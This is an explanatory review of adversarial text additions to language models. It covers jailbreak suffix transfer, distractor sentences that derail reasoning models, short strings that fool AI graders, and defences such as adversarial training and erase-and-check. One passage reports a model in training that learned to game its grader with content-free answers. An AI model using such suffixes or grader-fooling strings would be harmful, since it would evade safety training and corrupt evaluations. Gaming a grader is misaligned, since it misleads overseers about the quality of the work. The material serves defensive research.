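Song and colleagues' fluent phrases also transferred, though unevenly. Phrases found on an LSTM lowered the accuracy of BERT, a transformer, by about 51 percentage points on negative reviews but only 14 on positive ones. Phrases also transferred between classifiers trained on two collections of film reviews, lowering accuracy by 18 to 34 points.

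Models trained for different tasks can share artefacts because many of them start from similar web text. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) describes a search for triggers on RoBERTa, a general-purpose model, before it was adapted to a particular task. The triggers included "Email Cancel Send", which looks like the buttons on a web page. The paper attributes such triggers to unclean training text and reports that they affected classifiers built from RoBERTa for several tasks.

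Modern chat models differ more from one another, particularly in how developers train them to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, Zou and colleagues adapted the gradient search to find suffixes that overcome this training and reported that the suffixes transferred widely. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested this on 13 open models by measuring how much adding a trigger raised the share of harmful responses.

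Triggers found on Vicuna and Guanaco models transferred to some other models but had no measurable effect, on average, on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat or one of the Starling models. Developers had trained all three with preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the responses that people or other models rate more highly. Triggers did not transfer reliably even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. When Meade and colleagues searched for triggers directly on the larger version, its rate of harmful responses rose by an average of only 4 percentage points.

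Models that had learned safe behaviour only by imitating examples were much more vulnerable. They refused many harmful requests under normal conditions, but the search found effective triggers for them faster. Most of these triggers also worked on requests about other subjects, even though transfer between models was poor.

Meade and colleagues confirmed the earlier report of transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little effect on GPT-4. They claim only that this search does not reliably find transferable triggers, not that such triggers cannot exist. They gave a later version a more cautious title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, and its abstract describes the triggers as "not consistently transferable", where the first version described them as not universal.

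The results from 2019 and 2024 are compatible. The SNLI models learned one task from one set of examples, and the attacker only had to change a label. The chat models had different training, and the attacker wanted a particular kind of long response. The 2024 experiments also covered only open models with at most 13 billion parameters, so they do not show how the much larger models of 2026 would behave.

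### A sentence about cats

An attacker who only wants wrong answers can avoid gradients and use ordinary sentences. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, used a method called CatAttack to search for sentences that make reasoning models fail at mathematics. They found three triggers: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question asking whether the answer could be around 175.

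Reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, so the team searched on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model related to the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They started with 2,000 problems and discarded 382 that V3 got wrong without any attack. For each remaining problem, GPT-4o proposed text to add before or after it, V3 tried to solve the altered problem, and a third model checked the answer. If V3 was still right, GPT-4o revised its proposal, up to 20 times. V3 eventually gave wrong answers on 574 of the 1,618 problems, or 35%.

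The team gave the 574 altered problems to R1, which answered 114 of them incorrectly. People checked these failures by hand and found that about 60% of the altered problems had kept their original meaning, and that R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those. So only about half of the apparently successful attacks were genuine, even though the program had told GPT-4o to leave the problem unchanged and criticise its own edits. From these cases, the team picked the three additions that did not depend on a particular problem.

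They tested the triggers on R1 and a smaller Qwen model trained on R1's outputs, using 225 new problems. The table shows how many times more often each model answered incorrectly with a trigger added than without one.

| Trigger | DeepSeek R1 | Distilled Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| Saving advice | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Fact about cats | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Suggested answer | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

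According to the abstract, adding the fact about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The table does not support this for either model, and it shows no effect on R1.

In the last row, R1's error rate rises from 1.5% to 4.5%, or from about three problems in 225 to about ten. This increase may be due to chance, because a problem counts if any of the three triggers causes an error, which gives the model three chances to fail. If each response to an unaltered problem had a 1.5% chance of being wrong, three independent attempts would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time. The same calculation gives about 8.2% for the Qwen model, whose combined rate was 8.0%. The true figures for chance are probably lower, since errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, and it is unclear from the paper whether the baseline also allowed several attempts. The rates for single triggers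 are therefore better evidence. Two of the three triggers raised R1's error rate, by a factor of two at most.

*Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, from Weights & Biases, describes a later version of the study with 1,000 grade-school problems, in which some models became up to 700% more likely to answer incorrectly. Even an increase that large can leave few errors if the original error rate was low.

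The triggers also made responses longer. With a trigger added, 16.2% of R1's responses, 9.9% of those from OpenAI's o1 and 32.5% of the Qwen model's were more than twice as long as the response to the original problem. Reasoning models vary in length from one run to the next, and Rajeev and colleagues give no comparable figures for repeated runs without a trigger, so some of these differences could be chance. An attacker who makes responses longer raises the operator's costs even if the answers are right.

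### How the added text enters the reasoning

Two of the wrong answers suggest that models try to use the added sentence. In one problem, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and takes ten months to earn back her investment, so her monthly revenue must be $4,000. When the advice about saving 20% of earnings was added, the model answered $4,625. That would be correct if Kim saved 20% of her monthly profit and paid back the investment from the rest, so the model seems to have treated the advice as a condition of the problem.

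In the other case, R1 had to find the length of one side of a triangle. It solved the original problem in 2,346 tokens, with the correct answer of 61. With a question added at the end about whether the answer could be around 175, R1 used 16,420 tokens and ran into contradictions. It then reasoned that the problem suggested a value near 175 and gave that as its answer. Such a hint is not entirely irrelevant, because a person might also assume that whoever wrote it knew something.

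Sentences that a model can mistake for a condition or a hint may therefore do more harm than trivia. The results for R1 fit this idea, but those for the distilled model fit only partly, because the suggested answer harmed it no more than the fact about cats did.

Akimitsu's economics experiment gives broader evidence of the same kind of failure, although each irrelevant passage was specific to one problem. The share of responses with correct reasoning fell about as much as the share with correct answers, which suggests that the passage changed the method and not just the final calculation. Models also remained about as consistent over five attempts at the same problem, so asking a model again and comparing the answers would not reliably reveal that a passage had misled it.

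Research on the internal mechanism is less advanced. Kukreja and colleagues' finding that a few attention heads shift towards an irrelevant sentence partly explains it, but they used short factual prompts and small models. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) studies attention during reasoning that has got out of control and sorts the model's output into four states, including a loop. In one loop, the model was asked to remove the vowels from a sentence that contained an attacker's meaningless suffix, and it went back over the suffix to check what it should look like without vowels. As with the saving advice, the model treated the added text as part of its task.

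### Models that grade other models

Developers often use language models as graders, for example to compare systems, mark exam answers or decide which responses to reward in training. A fixed phrase that raises the grade of any answer would help a student cheat or a company inflate its benchmark score.

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for such phrases without gradients. They started with an empty phrase and tried every word in the vocabulary at the end of a few dozen texts. They kept the word that raised the grader's score most, then repeated the process for the next word. Where the grader's probabilities were available, the score was

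Σₖ k · P(k),

where k is a possible grade, such as 1 to 5, and P(k) is the probability that the grader assigns to it. Like the expected score in AddAny, this sum can improve before the most likely grade changes.

They ran the search on a model with 3 billion parameters and then tried the phrases on Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. Phrases of about five tokens could make these graders give the maximum score regardless of the text's quality. The phrases transferred much better than the triggers in Meade and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because raising a score is easier than getting a model to stop refusing.

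Graders were much harder to fool when they compared two answers than when they scored one alone. Raina and colleagues also had some success detecting the phrases by their high perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. Fluent phrases would probably be harder to detect this way.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a simpler weakness by accident while training a model with rewards from a grader that compared each answer with a reference solution. The model began to produce very short responses that contained no solution, and the grader kept accepting them. These responses replace the answer instead of adding to it, so they fall outside the additive sets, but they work like universal triggers because the same response succeeds on many questions.

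The team tested ten such strings, either symbols or generic openings, on graders across five sets of questions. On a set covering many subjects, Llama3-70B accepted them as correct 66.2% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51.4%, GPT-4o 10.4%, and o1 and Claude 4 less than 1%. Even the most effective string was accepted only 3.4% of the time by o1 and 4.1% by Claude 4 on this set. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, cites rates of up to 80–90% for a group of models that includes both.

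To fix this weakness, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 training examples and had GPT-4o-mini write new solutions. They kept only the first sentence of each, which usually introduces the solution without giving any of it, and labelled these sentences as incorrect. They then trained two graders on the original examples and these sentences. None of the ten test strings appeared among the added sentences.

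The new graders almost never accepted the strings on the questions from many subjects. But a grader trained on only the 160,000 original examples accepted them at most 0.5% of the time there, so adding the fragments to the training could help little. The benefit is clearer on a second set of general reasoning questions. For graders built from the same 7-billion-parameter model, the highest acceptance rate on that set was 11.5% without the fragments and 2.9% with them. The grader trained with the fragments still agreed closely with human judgements, so the training did not make it too strict.

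Removing the question from the grader's prompt also helped considerably, but asking the grader to reason first or taking a majority vote did not help reliably. The repair covers empty answers and openings. Zhao and colleagues leave to future work phrases at the end of an answer, which is where Raina and colleagues placed theirs.

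## Training models to ignore added text

Adversarial training, a natural response to these attacks, trains the model on the worst permitted version of each example. Finding that version is the slow part, because the program has to repeat the search as the model changes. Jia and Liang note that this is practical for images, where a gradient calculation quickly produces a damaging change, but not for tasks where the only available attacks are as slow as AddAny and AddSent.

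### Why word swaps are easier to train against

A substitution ball makes the search much cheaper, because the positions in the text are fixed and each has a short list of permitted words. Suppose that one position allows k words, with embeddings e₁ to eₖ. Instead of trying the words one at a time, the program can give the model a mixture,

w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ,

where the weights w are never negative and add up to one. Putting all the weight on one word gives that word, and other weights give points in between that nobody could type. The loss changes smoothly with the weights, so the program can use the gradient to adjust every position at once. For a ten-word sentence with nine choices per position, it adjusts 90 weights instead of comparing about 3.5 billion sentences.

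The mixtures fill a region called the convex hull of the permitted words. A model that answers correctly everywhere in this region also answers correctly for every permitted word. It is reasonable to require this when the words on each list have similar meanings and lie close together, because the region is then small.

Free insertions break this method because they move the later words, so a single harmless insertion can make every position uncertain. If "the film was good" becomes "honestly the film was good", a program that mixes the two position by position blends "the" with "honestly", "film" with "the", "was" with "film" and "good" with "was". If each position can vary separately, the region also covers strings such as "the the film was", which the attacker could not produce by adding one word.

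For suffixes, a defender can avoid this problem by reserving empty positions at the end of the text. But each position's list must then include the whole vocabulary, so ten positions need 500,000 weights. The region now spans words of every meaning, and a model can give the same answer throughout it only by almost completely ignoring those positions.

Training on the worst-case addition can also teach a model to ignore real evidence. If the added text is unrestricted, the most damaging addition may be a sentence that contradicts the original answer. Training would still treat that answer as correct, so the model would learn to disregard the contradiction.

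### Dividing the work between search and abstraction

*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) presents A3T, a training method built around this difference between swaps and insertions. The user lists the permitted changes and how often each may occur, for example up to two synonym swaps and up to two duplicated words. A3T handles some changes by search and others by abstraction.

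Search tries actual texts and keeps those that raise the model's loss the most. The loss it finds cannot exceed the true worst case but may be well below it. Abstraction instead builds a region that contains every permitted text and calculates an upper limit on the loss across that region. This limit may be far too high if the region also contains many texts the attacker could not produce.

To build the region for a change that may occur δ times, the program first lists every text xᵢ that a single change to the original x can produce. It then extends each change by a factor of δ:

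vᵢ = x + δ(xᵢ − x).

The convex hull of x and all the points vᵢ contains every text with up to δ changes. For example, suppose that in the string "ab", "a" may become "z" and "b" may become "g". One change gives "zb" or "ag". With δ = 2, each change doubles in length, and the point halfway between the two extended points is "zg", which has both changes.

The subtraction xᵢ − x only makes sense if the two texts have the same length, so this method cannot handle insertions or deletions. The team divided the changes by hand.

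| Change | Keeps the length? | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a character with a neighbour on the keyboard | Yes | Abstraction |
| Replace a word with a synonym | Yes | Abstraction |
| Swap two adjacent characters | Yes | Search |
| Insert a neighbouring character | No | Search |
| Duplicate a word | No | Search |
| Delete a character, or a common word such as "the" | No | Search |

A3T used search to handle swaps of adjacent characters, even though they don't change the text's length. When the team used abstraction for swaps too, the method worked about as well as A3T on news articles. On sentences from film reviews, accuracy on unaltered text fell to 58.8%, compared with 70.2% and 73.6% for two versions of A3T. The paper also describes the resulting robustness, 47.0%, as much lower than A3T's, but its table gives 35.2% and 48.7% for those two versions, so only the loss of accuracy on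 unaltered text is clear.

A3T helped against a very restricted kind of added text. In one test, the attacker could duplicate up to two words of a film-review sentence and replace up to two others with synonyms. For 47.9% of the sentences, a normally trained model classified every permitted version correctly. Training on examples found with HotFlip's gradient score raised this to 56.0%, and the best version of A3T raised it to 62.7%. Accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 82.4% to 79.0%.

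A twenty-word sentence has only 211 versions with up to two duplicated words, so the best version of A3T could try them all during training. Adding any two words to the end of the same sentence would allow 2.5 billion versions. The experiment shows that search can work when there are few possible additions, but it provides little evidence about attacks that can add any text.

### A model that learned the attack

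Jia and Liang avoided the repeated search by preparing their training examples in advance. They ran AddSent without its human editors to produce one rough distractor sentence for each training question. They then trained one copy of BiDAF from scratch on the original and altered examples, and a second copy on the original examples alone. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Test | Original training data | With distractors added |
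|---|---|---|
| Unaltered questions | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Almost all the benefit of training disappeared on AddSentMod, although the first two rows suggest that training had nearly solved the problem. AddSentMod differs from AddSent in only two ways, neither of which should matter to a reader. It puts the distractor at the start of the paragraph instead of the end, and it uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean".

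Jia and Liang concluded that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. It probably did not always ignore the last sentence, since that sentence sometimes contains the answer to an unaltered question, and the score on those questions hardly fell. It may have relied on a combination of clues, such as a familiar fake answer in the last sentence. Either way, it had learned to recognise the output of one program and had become little better at determining whether a sentence answers the question.

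### Removing the clues

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, changed the training examples so that models could not recognise distractors by their position or by a fixed set of fake answers. Their program, AddSentDiverse, puts each distractor at a random place in the paragraph and replaces AddSent's fixed fake answers with random answers of the same type from the SQuAD training data. A person named as the fake answer in one example can therefore be the correct answer in another.

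If the distractor always comes last, the correct answer is never in the last sentence, and the model can learn this pattern without reading the distractor or the sentence containing the answer. With random placement, the position of the correct answer follows almost the same distribution as in ordinary paragraphs, so the model cannot use position to tell them apart.

Wang and Bansal tested a stronger version of BiDAF, with ELMo embeddings and an extra attention layer. Altered examples made up 20% of both adversarial training sets. The table shows F1 on unaltered questions and under four versions of the attack. Each attack tries several distractors per question, and the lowest F1 counts.

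| Test | Ordinary training | AddSent training | AddSentDiverse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered questions | 84.65 | 83.76 | 83.49 |
| Distractor at the end (AddSent) | 42.45 | 79.55 | 76.95 |
| Distractor at the start | 41.46 | 51.96 | 77.45 |
| Distractor at a random place | 40.48 | 59.03 | 76.02 |
| At the start, with new fake answers (AddSentMod) | 41.96 | 46.85 | 77.06 |

The middle column shows the same failure that Jia and Liang found, this time in a better model, and helps to explain it. Moving the distractor to the start lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5.1. Most of the model's apparent robustness therefore depended on the distractor's position. Training on AddSentDiverse instead gave a score 2.6 points lower on the original attack but 30.2 points higher on AddSentMod.

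A separate comparison, which varied where the training distractors were placed, gave similar results. Models trained with all distractors at the start scored 79.81 when the test distractors were also at the start, but 60.22 when they were at the end. Models trained with distractors in the middle scored about 74 on both tests, possibly because a distractor there is harder to recognise by position alone, so the model had to learn more about the sentences. Models trained with randomly placed distractors scored slightly higher, with 77.38 when the test distractors were at the start and 76.33 when they were at the end.

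Varying the fake answers had a smaller effect. A model trained on randomly placed distractors with AddSent's fixed fake answers scored 73.65 on AddSentMod, compared with 77.06 when the fake answers in training also varied.

Wang and Bansal then added labels to the model's input to help it tell distractors from real evidence. The label on each question word showed whether the paragraph contained a synonym or antonym of it, and the words of the paragraph had similar labels. This raised the AddSent score from 76.95 to 78.91 and restored the score on unaltered questions to 84.49. With ordinary training, the same labels raised the AddSent score by only about two points, to 44.60. A model gains little from learning what an antonym implies if the sentence most similar to the question nearly always contains the answer.

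Of the final model's errors on AddSent, 63.7% were on questions it also got wrong without a distractor. In another 33.3%, or 46 cases, it took its answer from the distractor. Most of these distractors either had a changed name, which the synonym and antonym labels do not address, or were badly formed. The badly formed ones did answer the question, so some of these errors were caused by flaws in the attack.

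These results show that the model could handle new positions and new fake answers, but all four attacks still used AddSent's method of altering a question and turning it into a statement. Wang and Bansal hope their approach extends to other added text, but they did not test it on gibberish such as AddAny's or on universal triggers.

The small change on unaltered questions is only partial evidence that the model still uses the text it needs, because those paragraphs contain no late addition that changes the answer. A stricter test would add a correction to some paragraphs and a distractor to others, and require the model to change its answer only after the correction. A model that had become reluctant to change its answer would fail.

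### Inoculation with a few examples

A defender may need only a small set of altered examples. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu and colleagues (2019) proposed using such a set to find out why a model fails. They take a trained model and train it further on a small part of a difficult test set, called a challenge set. They stop when performance on the original development questions has not improved for five rounds, then test the model on new examples from both the original data and the challenge set.

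If the model now does well on both the original data and the challenge set, its original training data probably lacked variety. If it still fails on the challenge set, this kind of model may have a deeper weakness. If it gets worse on the original data, the two sets may contain conflicting patterns, such as different proportions of each label or accidental clues that appear in only one set.

AddSent contains a clue of this kind, because the distractor is always the last sentence. More generally, *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) suggests that fine-tuning may fit a model to the artefacts of the challenge set. It also notes that Liu and colleagues' analysis covers mostly natural language inference and little question answering.

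Jia and Liang's experiment shows how the diagnosis could go wrong, although it was not an inoculation, since it used a distractor for every training question. Training reduced the gap between scores on unaltered questions and on AddSent from 41 points to less than 5. Anyone who tested only on more AddSent examples would conclude that the model had just lacked variety in its training data, but the gap on AddSentMod was still 36 points. Fresh examples therefore need to come from a different attack as well as from unseen questions.

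### Training on short suffixes to resist long ones

Attacks on a deployed model may also be longer than any it was trained on. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studied this for suffixes that get chat models to comply with harmful requests. The risk that added text changes the correct response is less of a problem here than in reading comprehension, because the model should refuse whatever the suffix contains.

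Fu and colleagues train the model to refuse harmful requests that end in an attacker's suffix, and also to give good answers to ordinary instructions so that it does not refuse everything. Longer suffixes make stronger attacks but take more time and memory to find. They argue that defending against a suffix of length M only requires training on suffixes of length on the order of √M.

They derived this from a much simpler model, a transformer with a single attention layer and no non-linear steps. Its prompt contains N worked examples, each consisting of a vector x and a number y = w · x. The model isn't given the weights w, which are the same throughout the prompt, and has to predict y for a new vector. The attacker appends M more examples, calculating each y correctly but then moving its x by up to a fixed distance. In one dimension with w = 3, an unaltered example pairs 2 with 6. An attacker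 might change the 2 to 2.5, which would suggest that w is 2.4.

Fu and colleagues trained this model on suffixes of length M_train and proved an upper bound on its error against suffixes of length M_test. If d is the number of entries in each vector, the bound has the order

d + d²/N + N² · M_test² / M_train⁴.

Only the last term depends on the suffix lengths, and it contains the fourth power of the ratio √M_test / M_train. If a defender doubles the training length, the attack suffix can therefore be four times as long without changing the bound. Training at length 10 against an attack of length 25 gives a ratio of 0.5, and so does training at length 20 against an attack of length 100.

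The fourth power arises because training reduces the influence of the examples on the prediction. When the attack dominates training, this influence shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/M_train², and the squared error depends on its square, which gives M_train⁴. The model applies the same weights to the whole prompt, so in this setting training makes it robust by reducing the influence of the clean examples as well as the adversarial ones.

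The bound describes how the guarantee changes with the two lengths, but it does not show that the model still learns anything useful from the prompt. The full bound can never fall below 2T, where T is the average of the squared correct answer. A model that ignored the prompt and always answered zero would have an error of only T/2 by the paper's measure.

Fu and colleagues then trained five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They used training suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacks of 5 to 120 tokens. When the same search produced the training and test suffixes, the attack's success rate rose with √M_test / M_train in all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. This training took about 12 to 14 hours per model, compared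 with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

These results support training on short suffixes, but they are not evidence for the square root in particular. Longer attacks should raise the success rate and longer training suffixes should lower it, so the plain ratio M_test / M_train would probably also correlate with success.

The study also tested kinds of attack not used in training. For two other suffix searches, the correlation was significant only in some models. For another two, it was mostly absent because training had reduced their success almost to zero. Two further attacks did not use suffixes. After training on 20-token suffixes, the success rate of one fell to zero on both models tested, and that of the other fell from 84% to 42% on Vicuna-7B. The second attack's success rate was 55% after training on 50-token suffixes, so longer suffixes did not help against it.

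The analogy between the proof and these experiments is loose. The attacker in the proof can only move the vectors of otherwise correct examples a limited distance, and the suffix cannot be much longer than the prompt. Fu and colleagues compare replacing an empty token to moving a vector a fixed distance, but a short series of real tokens can contain an instruction or change the meaning of everything before it. The attacker in the proof also tries to cause any error, while those attacking language models try to get a particular response.

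Training made the language models somewhat less useful, but on ordinary instructions their answers still won close to half or more of their comparisons with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The models had therefore not learned to refuse everything. The comparisons do not show whether the models still gave proper weight to useful text at the end of a prompt.

### Training reasoning models on inserted tasks

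Zhang and colleagues trained models to resist their distractor injection attack, which adds an unrelated task and a conflicting instruction to a prompt. They started with a public collection of prompts and inserted distractors of random types at random positions. Three open-weight reasoning models then answered the altered prompts, and one of them, gpt-oss-120b, also judged whether each answer was correct and free of the distractor's influence. The team discarded prompts that all the models had handled well, since a model would learn little from them.

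They used the results for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learned to imitate about 5,100 good answers, and for preference training, in which it learned from 1,500 pairs to favour a good answer over a distracted or incorrect one. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Redux, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge, averaged over three types of inserted task: competition mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. The last column gives accuracy without a distractor after both kinds of training.

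| Model | Before training | Preference only | Fine-tuning only | Both | Both, no distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 4.5% | 4.9% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 82.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 13.7% | 14.4% | 60.7% | 60.6% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 7.2% | 7.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 30.2% | 30.0% | 38.5% | 39.0% | 65.3% |

The paper's conclusion describes the result for Qwen-3-8B as a rise in its "AIME score" from 4.9% to 57.8%. AIME is the mathematics competition that supplied some of the distractors, and the model was not scored on solving those problems. The 4.9% is the score after preference training. The untrained model scored about 4.5%, so nearly all the improvement came from fine-tuning.

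Training helped much less with some other tasks. On the test of following detailed instructions, Qwen-3-8B improved only from 37.1% to 46.8% under attack. DeepSeek-Llama-8B gained about two points on this test, reaching an average of 18.9% across the three distractor types. The paper reports a gain of 39.9 points for this model because it uses the sum of the three scores, 56.6%, instead of their average.

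The models became robust without ignoring their prompts altogether. Without distractors, Qwen-3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Redux fell only from 84.0% to 82.1%, and its score for following instructions rose from 85.0% to 85.6%. If it had learned to disregard every embedded instruction, that score would probably have fallen.

It is much less clear whether the models could resist an unfamiliar distractor. The training data included all three types of task used in the test, and the test always placed them in the middle of the prompt, one of the positions used in training. The training data and the test also both put the added task in a block of hidden instructions. The models may have learned to recognise this format, much as BiDAF learned to recognise AddSent. A fairer test would leave one type of task out of the training data, or present the added text as an ordinary statement.

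### Rewarding the use of evidence

Lee and colleagues tried to train models to find the useful part of a prompt, not just to resist the rest. They built a training set called NoisyInstruct from questions about mathematics, science, programming and other subjects. Each prompt contains a distractor, a hint with relevant background, both, or neither. The hints do not state the answer.

Lee and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and receives rewards for good ones. If the reward depended only on the final answer, a correct answer would earn the same reward whether the model used the evidence, remembered the answer or guessed. They therefore added a second reward, called RARE, which the model earns by using a marked part of its reasoning to copy or paraphrase the helpful information. Another model compares this passage with the correct reference and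 decides whether to give the reward, so the model being trained cannot earn it by ignoring its whole prompt.

The table shows harmonic means of the scores on their eleven tests with hard negatives, the passages written to resemble each question.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Special prompt, no training | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
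| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reward for the answer | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reward for the answer and evidence | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

Rewarding evidence as well as answers gained each model about two points over rewarding answers alone. The share of responses with distracted reasoning also fell during training, which supports the idea that the models were learning to use the right text. The DeepSeek model's score quadrupled, but its ordinary average over the eleven tests rose by only 58%, from 26.8 to 42.4.

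Some of the other gains are uncertain. For Qwen3-4B with random documents, the paper reports a rise from 35.7 to 55.5, but the harmonic mean of the eleven printed scores is about 44.6. With hard negatives, the model scores 24.6 before training in this comparison, but what appears to be the same model, also before training, scores 32.7 in the paper's main benchmark. Compared with 32.7, training would have helped very little.

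Supervised fine-tuning made most of these results worse, whereas it produced nearly all of Zhang and colleagues' improvement. Lee and colleagues blame catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities while learning from new examples. Differences between the attacks may also explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues' distractors contain an explicit instruction that a model can learn to ignore. A hard negative contains no such instruction, so the model has to compare its content with the question.

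Lee and colleagues took their training and test distractors from different sources and checked for overlap. But both sets contained the same three kinds of distractor: random documents, random chats and hard negatives written by the same procedure. The results show that the models could handle new examples of familiar kinds. This is a weaker test than Wang and Bansal's, which changed the attack itself by altering its position and fake answers.

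The models also scored higher on prompts without distractors after training with RARE. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to pick out relevant information helped with ordinary prompts, and that the undisturbed examples in NoisyInstruct preserved the models' existing abilities. By contrast, three methods that used another language model to reorganise or improve the prompt helped little, and sometimes removed information the task required.

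## Guarantees from erasing the added text

None of these training methods can guarantee that a new kind of addition will fail. Erase-and-check, the defence by Kumar and colleagues, can give a guarantee for additions up to a chosen length. It works with a filter that classifies each request to a language model as harmful or harmless. Deleting the right tokens would restore the original text, but the defender doesn't know which ones to delete, so the program tries all the possibilities.

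### One flag is enough

Suppose a neighbourhood forum uses a filter to block adverts. The filter flags "selling my old bicycle for fifty pounds", but the seller discovers that adding three meaningless words to the end gets the message through. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the whole message, then erases words one at a time from the end, running the filter again after each erasure. It blocks the message as soon as the filter flags any version. If the filter has flagged nothing after d erasures, where the defender chooses d, the message goes through.

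| Words erased | Text the filter reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | selling my old bicycle for fifty pounds maple orbit thus | allowed |
| 1 | selling my old bicycle for fifty pounds maple orbit | allowed |
| 2 | selling my old bicycle for fifty pounds maple | allowed |
| 3 | selling my old bicycle for fifty pounds | flagged |

The general proof takes three lines:

1. The filter flags the message P, and the attacker adds a suffix α of k tokens, where k is at most d.
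2. The program checks P + α with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to d tokens erased from the end, and the version with k tokens erased is P.
3. The filter flags P, and one flag is enough, so the program blocks P + α.

The proof holds whatever the suffix contains and however the attacker found it. With d = 10, the program makes eleven checks, which cover every suffix of up to ten tokens.

Some filters, such as a chat model told to classify messages, can give different answers on different runs. If such a filter flags P with probability p, erase-and-check blocks P + α with probability at least p. The defender can therefore measure the certified detection rate by counting how many unaltered harmful requests the filter flags, without running any attacks.

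Kumar and colleagues did this with requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful prompts. Llama 2, acting as the filter, flagged 92% of 520 prompts. DistilBERT, a small classifier that they trained on 400 of these prompts and on harmless ones, flagged all the remaining 120. These rates hold for any erase length, but the proof covers only requests that the filter flags without any attack, so it doesn't cover the 8% that Llama 2 missed. With only 120 test prompts, DistilBERT's true rate on similar prompts could still be about 97.5%, and it could be lower on requests unlike those in AdvBench.

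The proof fails if the seller substitutes even one word. If the seller writes "rehoming my old bicycle for fifty pounds", every version the program checks begins with "rehoming", and none of them is the original advert. The filter may still flag one of these versions, but the second line of the proof no longer holds. Adding letters to a word can have the same effect, because the tokenizer may then split the word differently. A program that erases words anywhere in the text could remove "rehoming", but the defender would then have to show that the filter also flags the advert with a word missing.

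### What the checks cost

The same proof works for text added elsewhere, as long as one of the deletions removes exactly the attacker's tokens. The program tries erasing each block of up to d neighbouring tokens for the insertion set, and each combination of up to d tokens for the infusion set. The table gives the number of checks for a received text of n tokens, including the added ones. The example uses ten original tokens, ten added tokens, d = 10 and a vocabulary of 50,000.

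| Additive set | Number of checks | Checks in the example | Altered texts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | d + 1 | 11 | about 10⁴⁷ |
| Insertion | 1 + nd − d(d − 1)/2 | 156 | about 10⁴⁸ |
| Infusion | C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) | 616,666 | about 2 × 10⁵² |

If the attacker may insert k separate blocks, the number of checks grows roughly as (nd)ᵏ.

Harmless prompts take the longest because the program stops early only when something is flagged. Kumar and colleagues timed them with the DistilBERT filter on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. For the infusion set, a prompt took 0.32 seconds with up to two erased tokens, 4.59 seconds with four and 28.11 seconds with six. Protection against a single inserted block was much faster, at 0.28 seconds for ten tokens and 0.30 seconds for thirty. The time barely rose because the harmless prompts averaged only 14 tokens, so most were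 too short to have longer blocks to erase.

Prompts in real use are often far longer. By the formula in the table, a 200-token prompt would need about 85 billion checks to protect against six scattered tokens, but only seven to protect against a six-token suffix. The difficulty of protecting against scattered tokens matters less if attackers add only suffixes or single blocks. Kumar and colleagues knew of no existing attack that scattered its tokens.

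The choice of filter also affects speed. DistilBERT ran up to 20 times faster than Llama 2 on suffixes and up to 40 times faster on insertions. With Llama 2, Kumar and colleagues could not raise the erase length for insertions above 12 without a serious loss of speed and accuracy.

### A guarantee for one label only

Blocking a message because of one flag protects the label "harmful", but it makes mistakes on harmless messages more likely. For example, the forum's filter might correctly allow "selling my old bicycle was a mistake" but flag "selling my old bicycle", which is left after the program erases the last three words.

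More checks mean more chances for such a mistake. Suppose the filter wrongly flags one harmless version in a thousand and its mistakes are independent. Eleven checks would then block about 1.1% of harmless messages, 156 checks would block about 14%, and 616,666 checks would block practically all of them.

Real filters can do much better than this, because versions of the same message resemble each other, so a filter's mistakes on them are not independent. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT on shortened versions of harmless prompts, so that it learned to allow them. They did not do the same with harmful prompts, because a fragment of a harmful request may be harmless. They instructed Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a request was too short or incomplete.

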